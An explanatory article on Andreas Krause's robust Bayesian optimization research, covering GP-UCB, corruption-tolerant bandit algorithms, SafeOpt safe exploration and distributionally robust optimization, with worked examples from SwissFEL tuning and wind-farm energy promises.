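# Andreas Krause's robust and risk-averse Bayesian optimization

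## Bayesian optimization and the reliability problem Krause set out to solve

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best input of an unknown function when every trial takes time or money, or wears out equipment. An engineer tuning a complicated machine usually has no formula for how its output depends on its settings, and cannot test every combination. Instead, the engineer can fit a probabilistic model to the trials made so far, use it to choose the next setting, run the machine and refit the model. Some versions of the method have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that may not hold for real machines. Between 2020 and 2022, Andreas Krause and his co-authors published methods that drop three of these assumptions.

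Krause is a computer scientist and professor at ETH Zurich, where he runs the Learning & Adaptive Systems research group. Falling Walls' short biography *Andreas Krause* (2022) describes the group's subject as "reliable data-driven decision making under uncertainty". He wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on gathering information optimally, became an assistant professor at Caltech in 2009 and moved to Zurich in 2011, according to ETH Board's *Mastermind of active machine learning* (2021). He was the founding chairman of the ETH AI Center and co-founded LatticeFlow, a company that works on robust AI. Krause developed the robust and risk-averse methods with collaborators, including Ilija Bogunovic, who co-authored every main paper.

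### A machine with one knob

The Swiss free-electron laser, SwissFEL, is a large X-ray source at the Paul Scherrer Institute. In slides for a January 2021 talk, *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Krause (2021) described tuning 24 of its parameters while it ran. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it has only one knob. The knob's position is x, and f(x) is the average beam quality at that position, measured so that 0 is the machine's usual level. A trial at x returns f(x) plus random noise.

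The model is a Gaussian process, a collection of random variables, one for each input, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. It gives a predicted mean and standard deviation at every knob position, including untried ones. Tried positions inform the predictions at untried ones through the kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A common choice, the squared exponential kernel, sets the correlation between the values at positions x and x' to exp(−(x − x')²/2l²), where l is a length that the user picks. When l is 1, the correlation is 0.61 for positions one unit apart and 0.01 for positions three units apart. Choosing a larger l means assuming a smoother function.

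One update is easy to do by hand. Let the variance before any data be 1 and the noise variance also be 1, and take n measurements at a single position. The general formulas then shrink to

predicted mean = (sum of the measurements)/(n + 1), variance = 1/(n + 1).

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary reading of 0 to the real ones. Readings of 1, 2 and 3 give a mean of 6/4 = 1.5, compared with their average of 2. The variance is 1/4, so the standard deviation is 0.5. At another position whose correlation with the first is r, the mean is 1.5r and the variance is 1 − 0.75r².

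| Knob position | Correlation r | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried three times | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| One unit away | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2.61 |
| Three units away | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.02 |

The last column is an upper confidence bound, and subtracting instead of adding gives the lower bound. A guarantee requires the true function to lie between the two bounds at every position and after every trial, with a high probability 1 − δ that the user chooses.

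No finite set of readings could justify such bounds if f could vary arbitrarily between them, so the theory assumes that the norm of f is at most some number B. The kernel defines both a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the norm, which measures how complex a function is relative to that kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, a single bump of height B in the shape of the kernel has norm exactly B, while functions with many sharp wiggles have much larger norms. The user has to supply B, and the guarantee no longer applies if the chosen value is smaller than the norm of f.

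### GP-UCB, and why optimism leads to learning

The standard algorithm, GP-UCB, comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, a paper of which Krause is one of four authors and which appeared at a conference in 2010. Each round has the same steps. Compute the mean and standard deviation at every input. Try the input where the mean plus beta times the standard deviation is highest. Record the result and update the model. (The original formula has the square root of beta as the multiplier; here beta is the multiplier itself.)

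If beta is 2 and the engineer can choose only from the three positions in the table, the next trial goes to the position one unit away. The position with three good readings scores slightly lower because those readings have already removed most of the uncertainty about it. Choosing by the mean alone would keep the engineer there, and Srinivas and colleagues warn that this rule tends to get stuck at local optima. Choosing by the standard deviation alone would explore the whole range evenly but ignore the values of the readings, since in this model the standard deviation depends only on where the trials took place.

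The usual measure of success is regret. The regret of one trial is f(x\*) − f(x), where x\* is the best input and x is the one tried, and the regret after T trials is the sum over those trials. The person running the machine can't observe regret because it depends on the unknown best value, but it can still be bounded in two steps.

If the confidence bounds hold, f(x\*) is no higher than the upper bound at x\*. That bound is no higher than the upper bound at x, because the algorithm chose the point with the highest upper bound. Since f(x) is no lower than the lower bound at x, the regret of the trial cannot exceed the gap between the two bounds at x, which is 2 × beta × the standard deviation there. A trial can therefore have high regret only where the model was very uncertain, and a trial there removes a good deal of uncertainty.

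How often can the corrections recur? The answer depends on the information gain, gamma_T, which is the most that T trials can teach about the function. In the one-position example with unit noise, n trials yield ½ log₂(n + 1) bits: one bit after 3 trials, two after 15, three after 63. Returns diminish quickly. Over a whole range of positions there is more to learn, but under a smooth kernel the positions share information, and Srinivas and colleagues proved that for the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions gamma_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1). They also showed that the squared regrets of all T trials add up to at most a constant times beta² × gamma_T. A list of T numbers whose squares add up to S has a sum of at most √(T × S), so

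regret after T trials ≤ √(constant × T × beta² × gamma_T).

For the squared exponential kernel, everything under the root except T grows only as a power of log T, which is why people say that regret grows roughly as the square root of T. If we ignore the logarithms, a hundred times as many trials produce ten times the total loss and a tenth of the average loss per trial.

The guarantee depends on how smooth the function is. Under the norm bound, the beta in the 2009 theorem grows with the square root of gamma_T, which makes the regret bound proportional to √T × gamma_T. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, and their information gain grows as a power of T. For a fairly ordinary Matérn kernel (smoothness parameter 2.5, two dimensions), the paper's formulas give a regret bound that grows as T to the power 1/2 + 6/11. Because that exponent is above 1, the bound grows faster than T and gives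 no useful guarantee in this case.

The constants are also very loose. With B = 1, gamma = 1, δ = 0.1 and t = 10, beta in the same theorem is about 171, and an interval of 171 standard deviations either side is too wide to be useful to an engineer. For their tests on simulated functions, Srinivas and colleagues started from a milder formula, valid when the function is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process, and still found that the algorithm did better with narrower bounds. With their 1,000 candidate inputs, narrowing the bounds reduces the first trial's multiplier from about 4.4 to about 2. They also tested the algorithm on temperature readings from 46 sensors in a laboratory and on speeds from 357 sensors along a Californian highway, where it did about as well as the best rules of thumb then in use. The theorem is good evidence about how regret grows with T, but much weaker evidence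 about the interval widths people use in practice. This limitation matters more when safety depends on those widths.

### Three assumptions, and the separate question of safety

The GP-UCB guarantee assumes that, given everything that has happened so far, the error in the next reading averages zero. A faulty or hacked detector that adds 3 to every reading at a poor knob position breaks this assumption. A corruption-tolerant algorithm from 2020 addresses that case.

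The basic setting also assumes known conditions, with f depending only on the knob. If the temperature of the hall also shifts the beam, a setting tuned for the forecast temperature may do badly when the actual temperature differs. Distributionally robust Bayesian optimization addresses this problem.

Regret also compares only averages, so two knob positions with the same average quality count as equal even if the beam is steady at one and erratic at the other. The mean-variance method of 2021 penalizes higher variance.

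Safe exploration, for which Krause's group is perhaps better known, is a separate problem in which some settings are unacceptable to try even once. At SwissFEL, for example, stray radiation can demagnetize the undulators, the rows of magnets that make the electrons emit light, and the laboratory then has to replace them. GP-UCB does not rule out such settings, since it will try any setting with a high enough upper bound.

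*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which Krause co-authored, introduced SafeOpt. This algorithm adds a safety constraint that f(x) must stay at or above a threshold h on every trial. The user supplies the threshold, a "seed" set of settings already known to be safe, and a limit L on how much f can change per unit of distance between settings. Suppose the lower confidence bound on f at a safe setting is 2 above the threshold and L is 1. Every setting within 2 units is then also safe, provided the bounds hold. Within this growing safe set, the algorithm considers settings that might still be the best and settings where a measurement might enlarge the set, and tries the most uncertain of them.

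With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, no trial violates the constraint, and after a finite number of trials the algorithm finds a setting within a chosen error of the best one it can reach by safe steps. It may never reach a better setting that lies on the far side of an unsafe region.

SafeOpt limits what may happen during the search. The three later methods bound how much value the search loses, or guarantee how good its answer is, under harder conditions, but they set no threshold that each trial must clear. SafeOpt does not cover those conditions. Sui and colleagues keep the assumption that errors average zero, so a tampered reading could lead SafeOpt to certify a dangerous setting as safe. Their constraint also applies to the average f(x), and a setting that is safe on average can still occasionally produce a bad outcome.

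### The grant, and what Krause has said

The European Research Council grant behind much of this work (number 815943, short name RADDICS) began in January 2019 and took SafeOpt as its starting point. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists its aim as more reliable data-driven decision making in cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines). The project planned to combine reinforcement learning (learning to act by trial and error) with statistical estimation and robust optimization, and to apply the results to robots, solar power plants and a free-electron laser. The final report on CORDIS, *Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the approach as estimating how uncertain a prediction is, "even under some possibly adversarial circumstances", and then acting safely under every model that remains plausible. The project's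 publication list on CORDIS includes the main papers on all three cases.

Krause's own statements from those years are mostly about engineering. In his abstract for an August 2020 talk, in Stojic's *Seminar* (2020), he called real-world exploration costly and "a potentially dangerous proposition" because it means trying actions with unknown consequences. In an interview, ETH Board's *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, which probably dates from 1 July 2021, he said that one can judge whether an AI system is trustworthy only in the context of a specific application, noting that a bad film recommendation matters far less than a mistake by an autonomous vehicle. His example of unexpected behaviour was a sticker on a road sign that defeats image recognition. He said that, as a researcher, he worried more about people using current technologies blindly or abusing them, and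 about unreliability and discrimination, than about science-fiction nightmares.

He was blunter in 2023, when an open letter called for a freeze on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a joint interview with Alexander Ilic, the AI Center's executive director, published by ETH News as *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, Krause doubted that anyone could enforce a freeze and expected one to push development out of sight. He called misinformation a real risk and said it annoyed him that the debate did not separate such risks from "science fiction – our world being taken over by machines". He also said that safer and more trustworthy AI needs fundamental research.

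No comparable statement by him from 2025 or 2026 has been found, and his advisory posts are weak evidence of his views. He joined the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 (ELLIS, 2023). The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024), represents a majority consensus, and its preface says that no member has to endorse every point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists him as a senior adviser, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not.

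## Optimizing when measurements are tampered with

When a detector is faulty or hacked, its reading at setting x is the true value f(x) plus random noise plus an extra change c, which need not average zero. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020) proved regret guarantees for this situation in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Earlier guarantees mostly covered a finite list of unrelated options. Using a kernel adds a weakness, because a false reading at one setting also distorts the predictions for nearby settings.

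The paper assumes the worst case, an adversary who picks every c, so the guarantees also cover a sensor that fails by accident. The adversary has a corruption budget C, which limits the sum, over all T trials, of the largest change it has prepared at any input in each trial. Shifting 20 readings by 0.5 uses 10 units of the budget, and so does shifting five readings by 2. Regret is still calculated from the true values f(x).

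The adversary knows f, the whole history of the run and the probabilities with which the algorithm will choose its next input, but not which input the algorithm will draw.

### How GP-UCB loses the best input

The 2020 paper illustrates the problem with a curve that has a high peak and a lower one. The adversary subtracts a third of the high peak's value from every reading taken near it, until a budget of 3.5 runs out. GP-UCB tries the high peak early and gets low readings, and its uncertainty there shrinks as if the readings were accurate. Soon its upper bound there falls below its upper bound at the lower peak.

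GP-UCB then discards the best region and runs the rest of the 50 trials around the lower peak. By then the adversary can't alter any more readings, but only new readings near the high peak could correct the error, and GP-UCB takes none. Each further trial adds about the same amount of regret, so the total grows in proportion to T.

### Wider bounds when the budget is known

If the engineer knows C, the simplest repair is to widen the confidence bounds by the most that tampering could have moved the predicted mean. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett show that, with the model's noise parameter set to 1, tampering can move the mean at any input by at most C times the standard deviation there. The algorithm is therefore GP-UCB with beta + C in place of beta.

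At the knob position with readings of 1, 2 and 3, the mean was 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. An adversary with a budget of 2 turns the 3 into a 1, which lowers the mean to 4/4 = 1. This shift of 0.5 is within the 2 × 0.5 = 1 that the formula allows for. With beta at 2, the new upper bound is 1 + (2 + 2) × 0.5 = 3, above the 2.5 that untampered readings would have given.

The regret argument for GP-UCB still applies. The regret of each trial is at most 2 × (beta + C) × the standard deviation at the chosen input, and those standard deviations add up to at most √(4 × T × gamma_T). Tampering therefore adds at most 4C × √(T × gamma_T) to the regret bound.

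Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Suppose f is one of two functions with values between −1 and 1, and any input that is good for one has a value under the other at least ½ below that function's maximum. The adversary sets the first C readings to zero, so the learner can only guess which function it faces, and for at least one of them it loses an amount proportional to C. This argument does not show whether C must also multiply √T, which the 2020 paper left open.

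### A fast learner and a slow one

Wider bounds make the engineer use more trials for exploration, even if nobody tampers with the measurements. The paper's second algorithm, Fast-Slow GP-UCB, avoids this by running two learners on separate data. On each trial, it picks the slow learner with probability 1/C and the fast learner otherwise.

On average, the slow learner receives only about 1/C of a total corruption of C, or about 1. With high probability it receives at most 3 + B₀ × ln(1/δ), where B₀ limits the size of f and of any single change. For B₀ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 5.3 regardless of C, so widening the slow learner's bounds by a constant amount keeps them valid. Tampering can invalidate the fast learner's ordinary bounds, so the fast learner scores each input by the lower of the two learners' upper bounds. It therefore never tries an input that the slow learner has ruled out.

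The algorithm also checks for tampering by comparing the two sets of bounds. If the fast learner's upper bound at some input is below the slow learner's lower bound there, at least one of the bounds is wrong. The algorithm treats this as evidence of tampering and switches permanently to GP-UCB with the full widening.

The slow learner doubles the width of its bounds when it chooses an input and uses the normal width when it rules inputs out. With a single width, a poor input could end up with an upper bound just under the value of the peak, and the learner would then neither try it again nor rule it out.

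Without tampering, the regret is within a constant factor of GP-UCB's, and the bound does not depend on C. Tampering multiplies the bound by roughly C, because the fast learner makes about C trials for each trial of the slow learner and may repeat a mistake on all of them.

All of this requires that the adversary cannot see the draw. Otherwise, it could use the whole budget on the slow learner, whose bounds allow for only a small part of it. The adversary might still prepare a change only at the input that the slow learner would choose, but the budget is defined so that this change counts against C even when the draw selects the fast learner.

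If C is unknown, a third algorithm replaces the two learners with about log₂(T) layers and uses layer k with probability 1/2^k. For 10,000 trials there are 14 layers. If C is 100, layer 7, which is used with probability 1/128, and all higher-numbered layers receive little enough corruption to be reliable. The algorithm works without identifying these layers. Whenever a layer rules out an input, all lower-numbered layers drop it too, so the reliable layers gradually correct the others. The regret bound has the same form as before, with slightly larger logarithmic factors, but the corrections come slowly because layer 7 gets only about 78 of the 10,000 trials.

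### Repeating a few inputs

Widening by C times the standard deviation is often far too cautious. Suppose the engineer takes 99 measurements at one knob position. The predicted mean is their sum divided by 100, so a total corruption of C moves it by at most C/100. The standard deviation is 1/10, so the 2020 formula allows for a shift of C/10, which is ten times larger.

Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, again including Krause and Scarlett, designed an algorithm to address this gap in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (2022). They assume that the corruption budget C is known but let the adversary see the chosen input before tampering with the measurement. The budget now counts only the changes the adversary actually makes.

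The algorithm divides its run into epochs, each about twice as long as the last. It plans each epoch before taking any of that epoch's measurements, which is possible because uncertainty depends only on where the trials take place. It repeatedly selects the most uncertain input that it hasn't eliminated, and it recalculates the uncertainties only after the planned trials have added a set amount of information, so it selects the same input many times in a row. The algorithm then measures each selected input at least a minimum number of times, averages the readings for each input and fits the model to that epoch's data alone. Finally, it eliminates every input whose upper bound lies below the highest lower bound. The minimum number of repeats comes from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an earlier paper by Bogunovic, Losalka, Krause and Scarlett on functions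 that are linear in d known features.

Repeating measurements at an input protects against tampering because an adversary has to falsify many of the readings to shift their average. Averaging the readings does not by itself change a Gaussian process prediction, which already gives repeated readings equal weight.

A short calculation, ignoring constants, gives the size of the new corruption term. An epoch of n trials uses at most about gamma_T different inputs, so each has at least n/gamma_T readings. The paper's formula widens the bounds by C × gamma_T/√n standard deviations, and by the end of the epoch the largest standard deviation is about √(gamma_T/n). Multiplying the two gives a possible loss of C × gamma_T^(3/2)/n on each trial of the next epoch. That epoch has about 2n trials, so n cancels. Since there are only about log₂(T) epochs, tampering adds roughly C × gamma_T^(3/2) to the total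 loss, compared with C × √(T × gamma_T) in 2020. The new term has no separate factor of √T, though gamma_T can still grow with T.

### How good the bounds are

In *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), Cai and Scarlett proved the first lower bound that depends on C and T together. To compare it with the two methods, suppose an adversary shifts 1% of 10,000 measurements by 1, so C = 100. The table gives the corruption terms without constants, using natural logarithms.

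| | Squared exponential kernel, one dimension | Squared exponential kernel, two dimensions | Matérn kernel (smoothness 2.5), two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 30,000 | 92,000 | 37,000 |
| 2022 method | 2,800 | 78,000 | 5,200 |
| Lower bound for any method | 300 | 920 | 770 |

If no trial can lose more than 1, the total loss over 10,000 trials cannot exceed 10,000, so a bound above that is uninformative. The 2020 bound is above 10,000 in all three columns. The 2022 bound is below it in one dimension but above it for the squared exponential kernel in two. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues call their result near-optimal for that kernel because it differs from the lower bound only in the power of log T. At 10,000 trials in two dimensions, that difference is a factor of 85.

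These numbers are crude. In two dimensions, the figure for the squared exponential kernel is 15 times as high as the figure for the Matérn kernel, even though the squared exponential kernel assumes a smoother function and should make the problem easier. The missing constants are probably responsible. The formulas are a better guide to what happens as T grows. If 1% of readings are corrupted however long the run lasts, C grows in proportion to T, and the lower bound implies that no method can bring the average loss to zero.

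### Tests under attack

The 2022 paper also contains the first experiments on this problem. They use two functions with 100 candidate inputs each. One is a random draw from a Gaussian process, and the other is a simulation of a robot pushing an object to a target. Each run had 50,000 trials and a budget of 50 or 100, and every test was repeated ten times.

They tried five attacks. Two lowered the readings outside a chosen region to steer the algorithm into it, one by capping them and the other by subtracting a fixed amount. Two more set the reading to −1 whenever the algorithm tried one of the best remaining inputs, counting the top three in one attack and the top five in the other. The fifth reversed the sign of the reading.

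Four of the attacks defeated GP-UCB on the random function, and two defeated it on the robot task. The total corruption was small. On the random function, the subtraction attack lowered each reading it altered by 1, so a budget of 50 allowed 50 false readings out of 50,000, yet GP-UCB's regret still grew linearly.

Both robust methods withstood all five attacks. The older one, GP-UCB with wider bounds, has a weaker guarantee but usually had lower regret than the newer one. The authors suggest that the 2020 analysis may be loose, or that the 2022 bound hides large constants. They also tested attacks that began only after an algorithm had started to rule out inputs. The results were similar, although in two runs the newer method finished with a slightly worse input.

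The authors found the prescribed widening too conservative and reduced it in these tests, so the tests do not check the theorems directly. For the older method they used a tenth of C, which at C = 100 means adding 10 to the multiplier instead of 100, and they made a similar reduction for the newer method. The experiments are good evidence that moderate widening works against these attacks, but the guarantee against every possible attack does not cover the versions they ran.

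### One enormous outlier

A crashed experiment can return a value that is wrong by any amount. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) object that one such reading exhausts any finite corruption budget and voids the guarantees of both earlier methods. The objection carries some weight because Bogunovic helped develop those methods. The three authors instead limit the number of corrupted readings but not their size.

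Their algorithm gives each reading a weight. A reading within a set distance of its expected value counts fully, as in an ordinary Gaussian process. Beyond that distance, the weight falls quickly enough that even an infinite reading has a limited effect. The simpler version uses zero as every expected value and sets the distance from known limits on the function and the noise. With the squared exponential kernel, its regret stays sublinear as long as the number of corrupted readings grows more slowly than T^(1/4). A second version uses another robust model to compute the expected values, but its proof covers only about T^(1/7) corrupted readings. Without outliers, both versions match GP-UCB's regret bound.

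For 10,000 trials, T^(1/4) is 10, so this theory does not cover the earlier example of 100 readings shifted by 1. The budget theory covers that example but not a single reading shifted by a million. Di and Gu (2026) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that if uncorrupted readings always lie in a known range, the learner can clip every reading to that range. If the range runs from −M to M, an outlier of any size then uses up at most 2M of the budget, which narrows the gap between the two theories. With the squared exponential kernel, clipping followed by the 2022 method would in theory tolerate a number of outliers that grows almost in proportion to T. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody can name a plausible range, but setting the distance in the simpler version of the 2025 algorithm requires much the same knowledge.

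On a standard one-dimensional test function, the second version of the 2025 method kept its regret low over 100 trials in the corrupted setting, while GP-UCB had the highest regret of all the methods. The robust methods also did better than GP-UCB at tuning an image classifier's learning rate and weight decay when simulated crashes returned a score of −2. On a lunar-landing task with 36 parameters, the new methods were ahead after 300 trials, but no method had converged. In these tests, the algorithm estimated the number of corruptions from the data rather than being given it. The authors compared it with GP-UCB and two other outlier-resistant methods, but not with the 2020 or 2022 algorithms.

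### What the adversary can see and change

An adversary can do less harm if it must choose how to change a measurement before seeing the learner's input. In a 2021 paper on bias-robust Bayesian optimization, Kirschner and Krause assumed that the change could not depend on the chosen input. Their method reduces the problem to learning from comparisons between inputs, because a bias shared by two inputs cancels when they are compared. According to Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, the method reaches regret bounds similar to those for clean data even if every reading is off by a constant amount, so that total corruption grows in proportion to T. No similar guarantee is possible against an adversary that sees the input before choosing the change.

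The sharpest results are for linear functions. When the adversary sees the chosen input, the linear method of Bogunovic and his co-authors had a corruption term of d^(3/2) × C, and they proved that no method could do better than dC. Later work matched this lower bound, with regret of about d√T + dC. If the adversary must commit before the input is drawn, the corruption term falls to √d × C, with C measured by the largest change at any input, as in the 2020 paper. Di and Gu proved that dC is still attainable when the adversary sees the input and the linear function changes from trial to trial. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) also allows noise with occasional extreme values, and achieves d√T + dC when the noise has finite variance.

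None of these results improves the 2022 bound for squared exponential or Matérn kernels. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives uncertain readings less weight, which may be a way to improve it. Its corruption term is C times the eluder dimension, a measure of how many trials can each still reveal something new about the function. If a kernel's eluder dimension grows no faster than its information gain, this term would be about C × gamma_T instead of C × gamma_T^(3/2).

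Iwazaki (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits*, obtains regret of about √(T × gamma_T) with no corruption term, but for a different problem. In that problem, the adversary replaces the function on each trial, and the value the learner observes is the value it actually receives. Regret compares the learner with the best single input for that sequence of functions. Tampering with a detector, by contrast, makes the reading false but leaves the beam quality unchanged.

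In 2021, Bogunovic and Krause also studied functions that do not fit the assumed kernel, again using wider confidence bounds. If the best function that fits the kernel differs from the true function by at most ε everywhere, the effect is like that of an adversary who changes each measurement by up to ε, for a total of up to ε × T over T trials.

Most of these guarantees need a value for C, which an engineer can rarely measure. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, studied K unrelated options and an adversary that sees each choice. Their algorithm does not need to know C and has regret of about √(KT) + KC², but this guarantee becomes useless once C is around √T. For linear functions, *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that such a weakness is unavoidable for any algorithm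 that does not know C and has regret of about d√T on clean data. An adversary with a budget of roughly √T can force that algorithm's regret to grow in proportion to T. Over 10,000 trials, that budget is about 100, enough to shift 1% of the readings by 1. An algorithm that knows C would still have regret that grows more slowly than T at that budget. An engineer can supply an upper limit on C instead of its exact value, but the regret bound then grows with that limit, even if the actual tampering is much smaller.

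## Optimizing when conditions differ from the forecast

The operator of a wind farm has to promise how much energy it will deliver in the next hour before knowing how hard the wind will blow. The promise is the input x. The wind output c is a context, a condition that affects the result but that the operator cannot set. Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*, tested their method on this problem. Krause is the last of the paper's four authors. The reward is

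x + 0.1 × (c − x) if the output covers the promise, and c − 5 × (x − c) if it falls short.

Each promised unit that the farm delivers earns 1, each surplus unit earns 0.1, and each missing unit costs a penalty of 5.

Suppose the forecast gives a 0.9 probability of a windy hour with an output of 10 and a 0.1 probability of a calm hour with an output of 4. Promising 10 earns 10 if the hour is windy and 4 − 30 = −26 if it is calm, while promising 4 earns 4.6 if it is windy and 4 if it is calm.

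An operator who trusts the forecast uses stochastic optimization, which maximizes the average reward under that forecast. Here it leads to a promise of 10, which earns 6.4 on average against 4.54. Worst-case robust optimization ignores the probabilities and scores each promise by its worst context, so it always picks 4. Distributionally robust optimization lies between the two. The operator specifies an uncertainty set of distributions close to the forecast and picks the promise whose lowest average reward across that set is highest.

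| Probability of a calm hour | Average reward for promising 10 | Average reward for promising 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the forecast) | 6.40 | 4.54 |
| 0.15 | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| 0.30 | −0.80 | 4.42 |
| 1.00 | −26.00 | 4.00 |

The robust choice is still to promise 10 if the calm probability could be as high as 0.15, but it drops to 4 if that probability could reach 0.3. The switch happens near 0.153. Even the robust choice protects only the average result, so an operator who allows for a calm probability of up to 0.15 and promises 10 still loses 26 in every calm hour.

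The paper's introduction describes distributional shift as one of the most prevalent concrete challenges in AI safety, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It adds that a mismatch between assumed and true conditions can lead to unsafe or unreliable behaviour. The method addresses a narrow version of this challenge, in which the user can list the possible contexts in advance and limit how far their probabilities may move.

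### The earlier worst-case method

Bayesian optimization already had an algorithm for the worst-case objective, StableOpt, which Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues introduced without Krause in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). In their main example, the engineer chooses a knob position, but the knob may slip by up to a known distance. A broad peak is then better than a slightly higher narrow one, because a small slip from the narrow peak loses most of its value. GP-UCB uses only the value of f at the chosen position, so it tends to settle on the narrow peak.

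StableOpt scores each position by the lowest upper confidence bound among the points a slip could reach, and picks the position with the highest score. It then measures at the point within reach of that position that has the lowest lower confidence bound, where the value might be worst. The same rule works for contexts, with a list of possible contexts in place of the possible slips. For the squared exponential kernel, Bogunovic and colleagues showed that StableOpt can come within η of the best worst-case value in about 1/η² trials, times a power of log(1/η). They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this except in the power of the logarithm.

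The guarantee is strong, but the objective can lead to very cautious choices. In the wind example, it selects the option with a guaranteed value of 4 even if only one hour in a million is calm.

### How far a distribution may move

An uncertainty set needs a measure of distance between distributions. Kirschner and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy. Take every function of the context whose norm, under a chosen kernel, is at most 1, and find the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. That largest difference is the distance. For a finite list of contexts it equals

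√((w − w')ᵀ M (w − w')),

where w and w' list the probabilities under the two distributions and M holds the kernel value for each pair of contexts.

With only two contexts, moving an amount p of probability from one to the other gives a distance of p × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the kernel value between them. The distance is therefore smaller when the same amount of probability moves between similar contexts than between very different ones. Under a squared exponential kernel with length 6, r is 0.61 for outputs of 4 and 10. Raising the calm probability from 0.1 to 0.15 then gives a distance of 0.044, and raising it to 0.3 gives 0.18. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the forecast, which the paper calls the reference distribution.

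### The algorithm

At the start of each trial, the learner receives a reference distribution and a radius. It computes the upper confidence bound for every combination of input and context. For each input, it solves a convex optimization problem to find the distribution in the uncertainty set that minimizes the average of those upper bounds. It tries the input whose minimum average is highest, observes the context and the reward, and updates the model.

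Suppose that, early in a run, the upper bounds for a promise of 10 are 11 in a windy hour and −20 in a calm one, while the upper bounds for a promise of 4 are 5 in a windy hour and 4.5 in a calm one. If the calm probability can be as high as 0.3, the lowest averages are 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.7 for a promise of 10 and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 4.85 for a promise of 4, so the algorithm tries 4. Like GP-UCB, it uses upper bounds on the unknown function, but it averages them using the least favorable weather probabilities allowed.

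### Three guarantees

The paper measures success by robust regret, which compares the chosen input's lowest average over the uncertainty set with that of the best robust input. In the general setting, the radius and the reference distribution can change from trial to trial, and the true distribution can be anything in the uncertainty set. With high probability, and apart from constants and a small logarithmic term,

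robust regret ≤ beta × √(T × gamma_T) + B' × (sum of the radii).

The first term is the usual one for GP-UCB. In the second term, B' measures how strongly a shift in the contexts can change the average reward. If the radius stays constant, this term grows in proportion to T, so the bound does not guarantee that the average loss per trial approaches zero.

Kirschner and colleagues call this linear growth unsatisfying but apparently unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose every hour during the trials is windy, although the uncertainty set also allows for calm hours. A learner that does not know the reward formula never learns what reward a promise of 10 earns in a calm hour. It therefore cannot identify the robust choice however long it runs, and may lose an amount proportional to the radius on every trial. This argument is convincing, but it is only a sketch and does not prove a lower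 bound. Kirschner and colleagues expect the problem to matter little in practice if the true distribution covers the contexts well.

They describe two ways around it. If the true distribution never changes, the learner can use the contexts it has already seen as its reference distribution. After t observations, with probability 1 − δ, the true distribution lies within

(2 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√t

of the observed frequencies. The radius can therefore shrink as 1/√t. Radii of exactly 1/√t add up to about 200 over 10,000 trials, while a constant radius of 1 adds up to 10,000. The extra regret then grows only as √T, up to logarithms.

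This formula can be very cautious. If δ = 0.1 and the observed share of calm hours stays at 0.1, then with the kernel used above, the radius is large enough that the method favours a promise of 4 until the operator has about 7,900 observations, or 11 months of hourly data. In a binomial calculation, 0.153 is already two standard errors from the observed share after about 130 independent observations. The theorem's radius is larger still, because it has to hold on all trials at once.

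The other way to avoid the problem is to use a simulator. An engineer tuning a building's heating, for example, can simulate any weather. The algorithm picks the input as before, then runs the simulator in the context where the model is most uncertain about that input's performance. The extra term disappears, and robust regret is at most 2 × beta × √(T × gamma_T), the standard rate. If the reference distribution and radius are fixed, the engineer can also use lower confidence bounds to pick one of the tried inputs for the real building. That input's lowest average is within 2 × beta × √(gamma_T/T) of the best possible.

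### Tests on synthetic functions and wind data

The experiments compare the method with StableOpt and with a version of GP-UCB that maximizes the average upper bound under the reference distribution. All three use a multiplier of 2 for the confidence bounds instead of the more cautious theoretical value.

Each of the two synthetic tests averages 50 runs. The reference distribution is centred on 0.5, while the true one is centred on 0.45 and has a wider spread. On one function, the three objectives have different solutions, and the robust regret of both baselines grows linearly when the radius does not shrink. On the other function, all three objectives have the same solution. The radius equals the exact distance between the two distributions, which a real user would not know.

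The wind test used hourly power data from 2013/14, with the previous 48 hours as the reference distribution for the next hour. The algorithms ran 100 simulated trials for each hour, and the earnings from each promise were then calculated using the recorded output. The test also included a baseline of promising nothing and collecting only the 0.1 per surplus unit.

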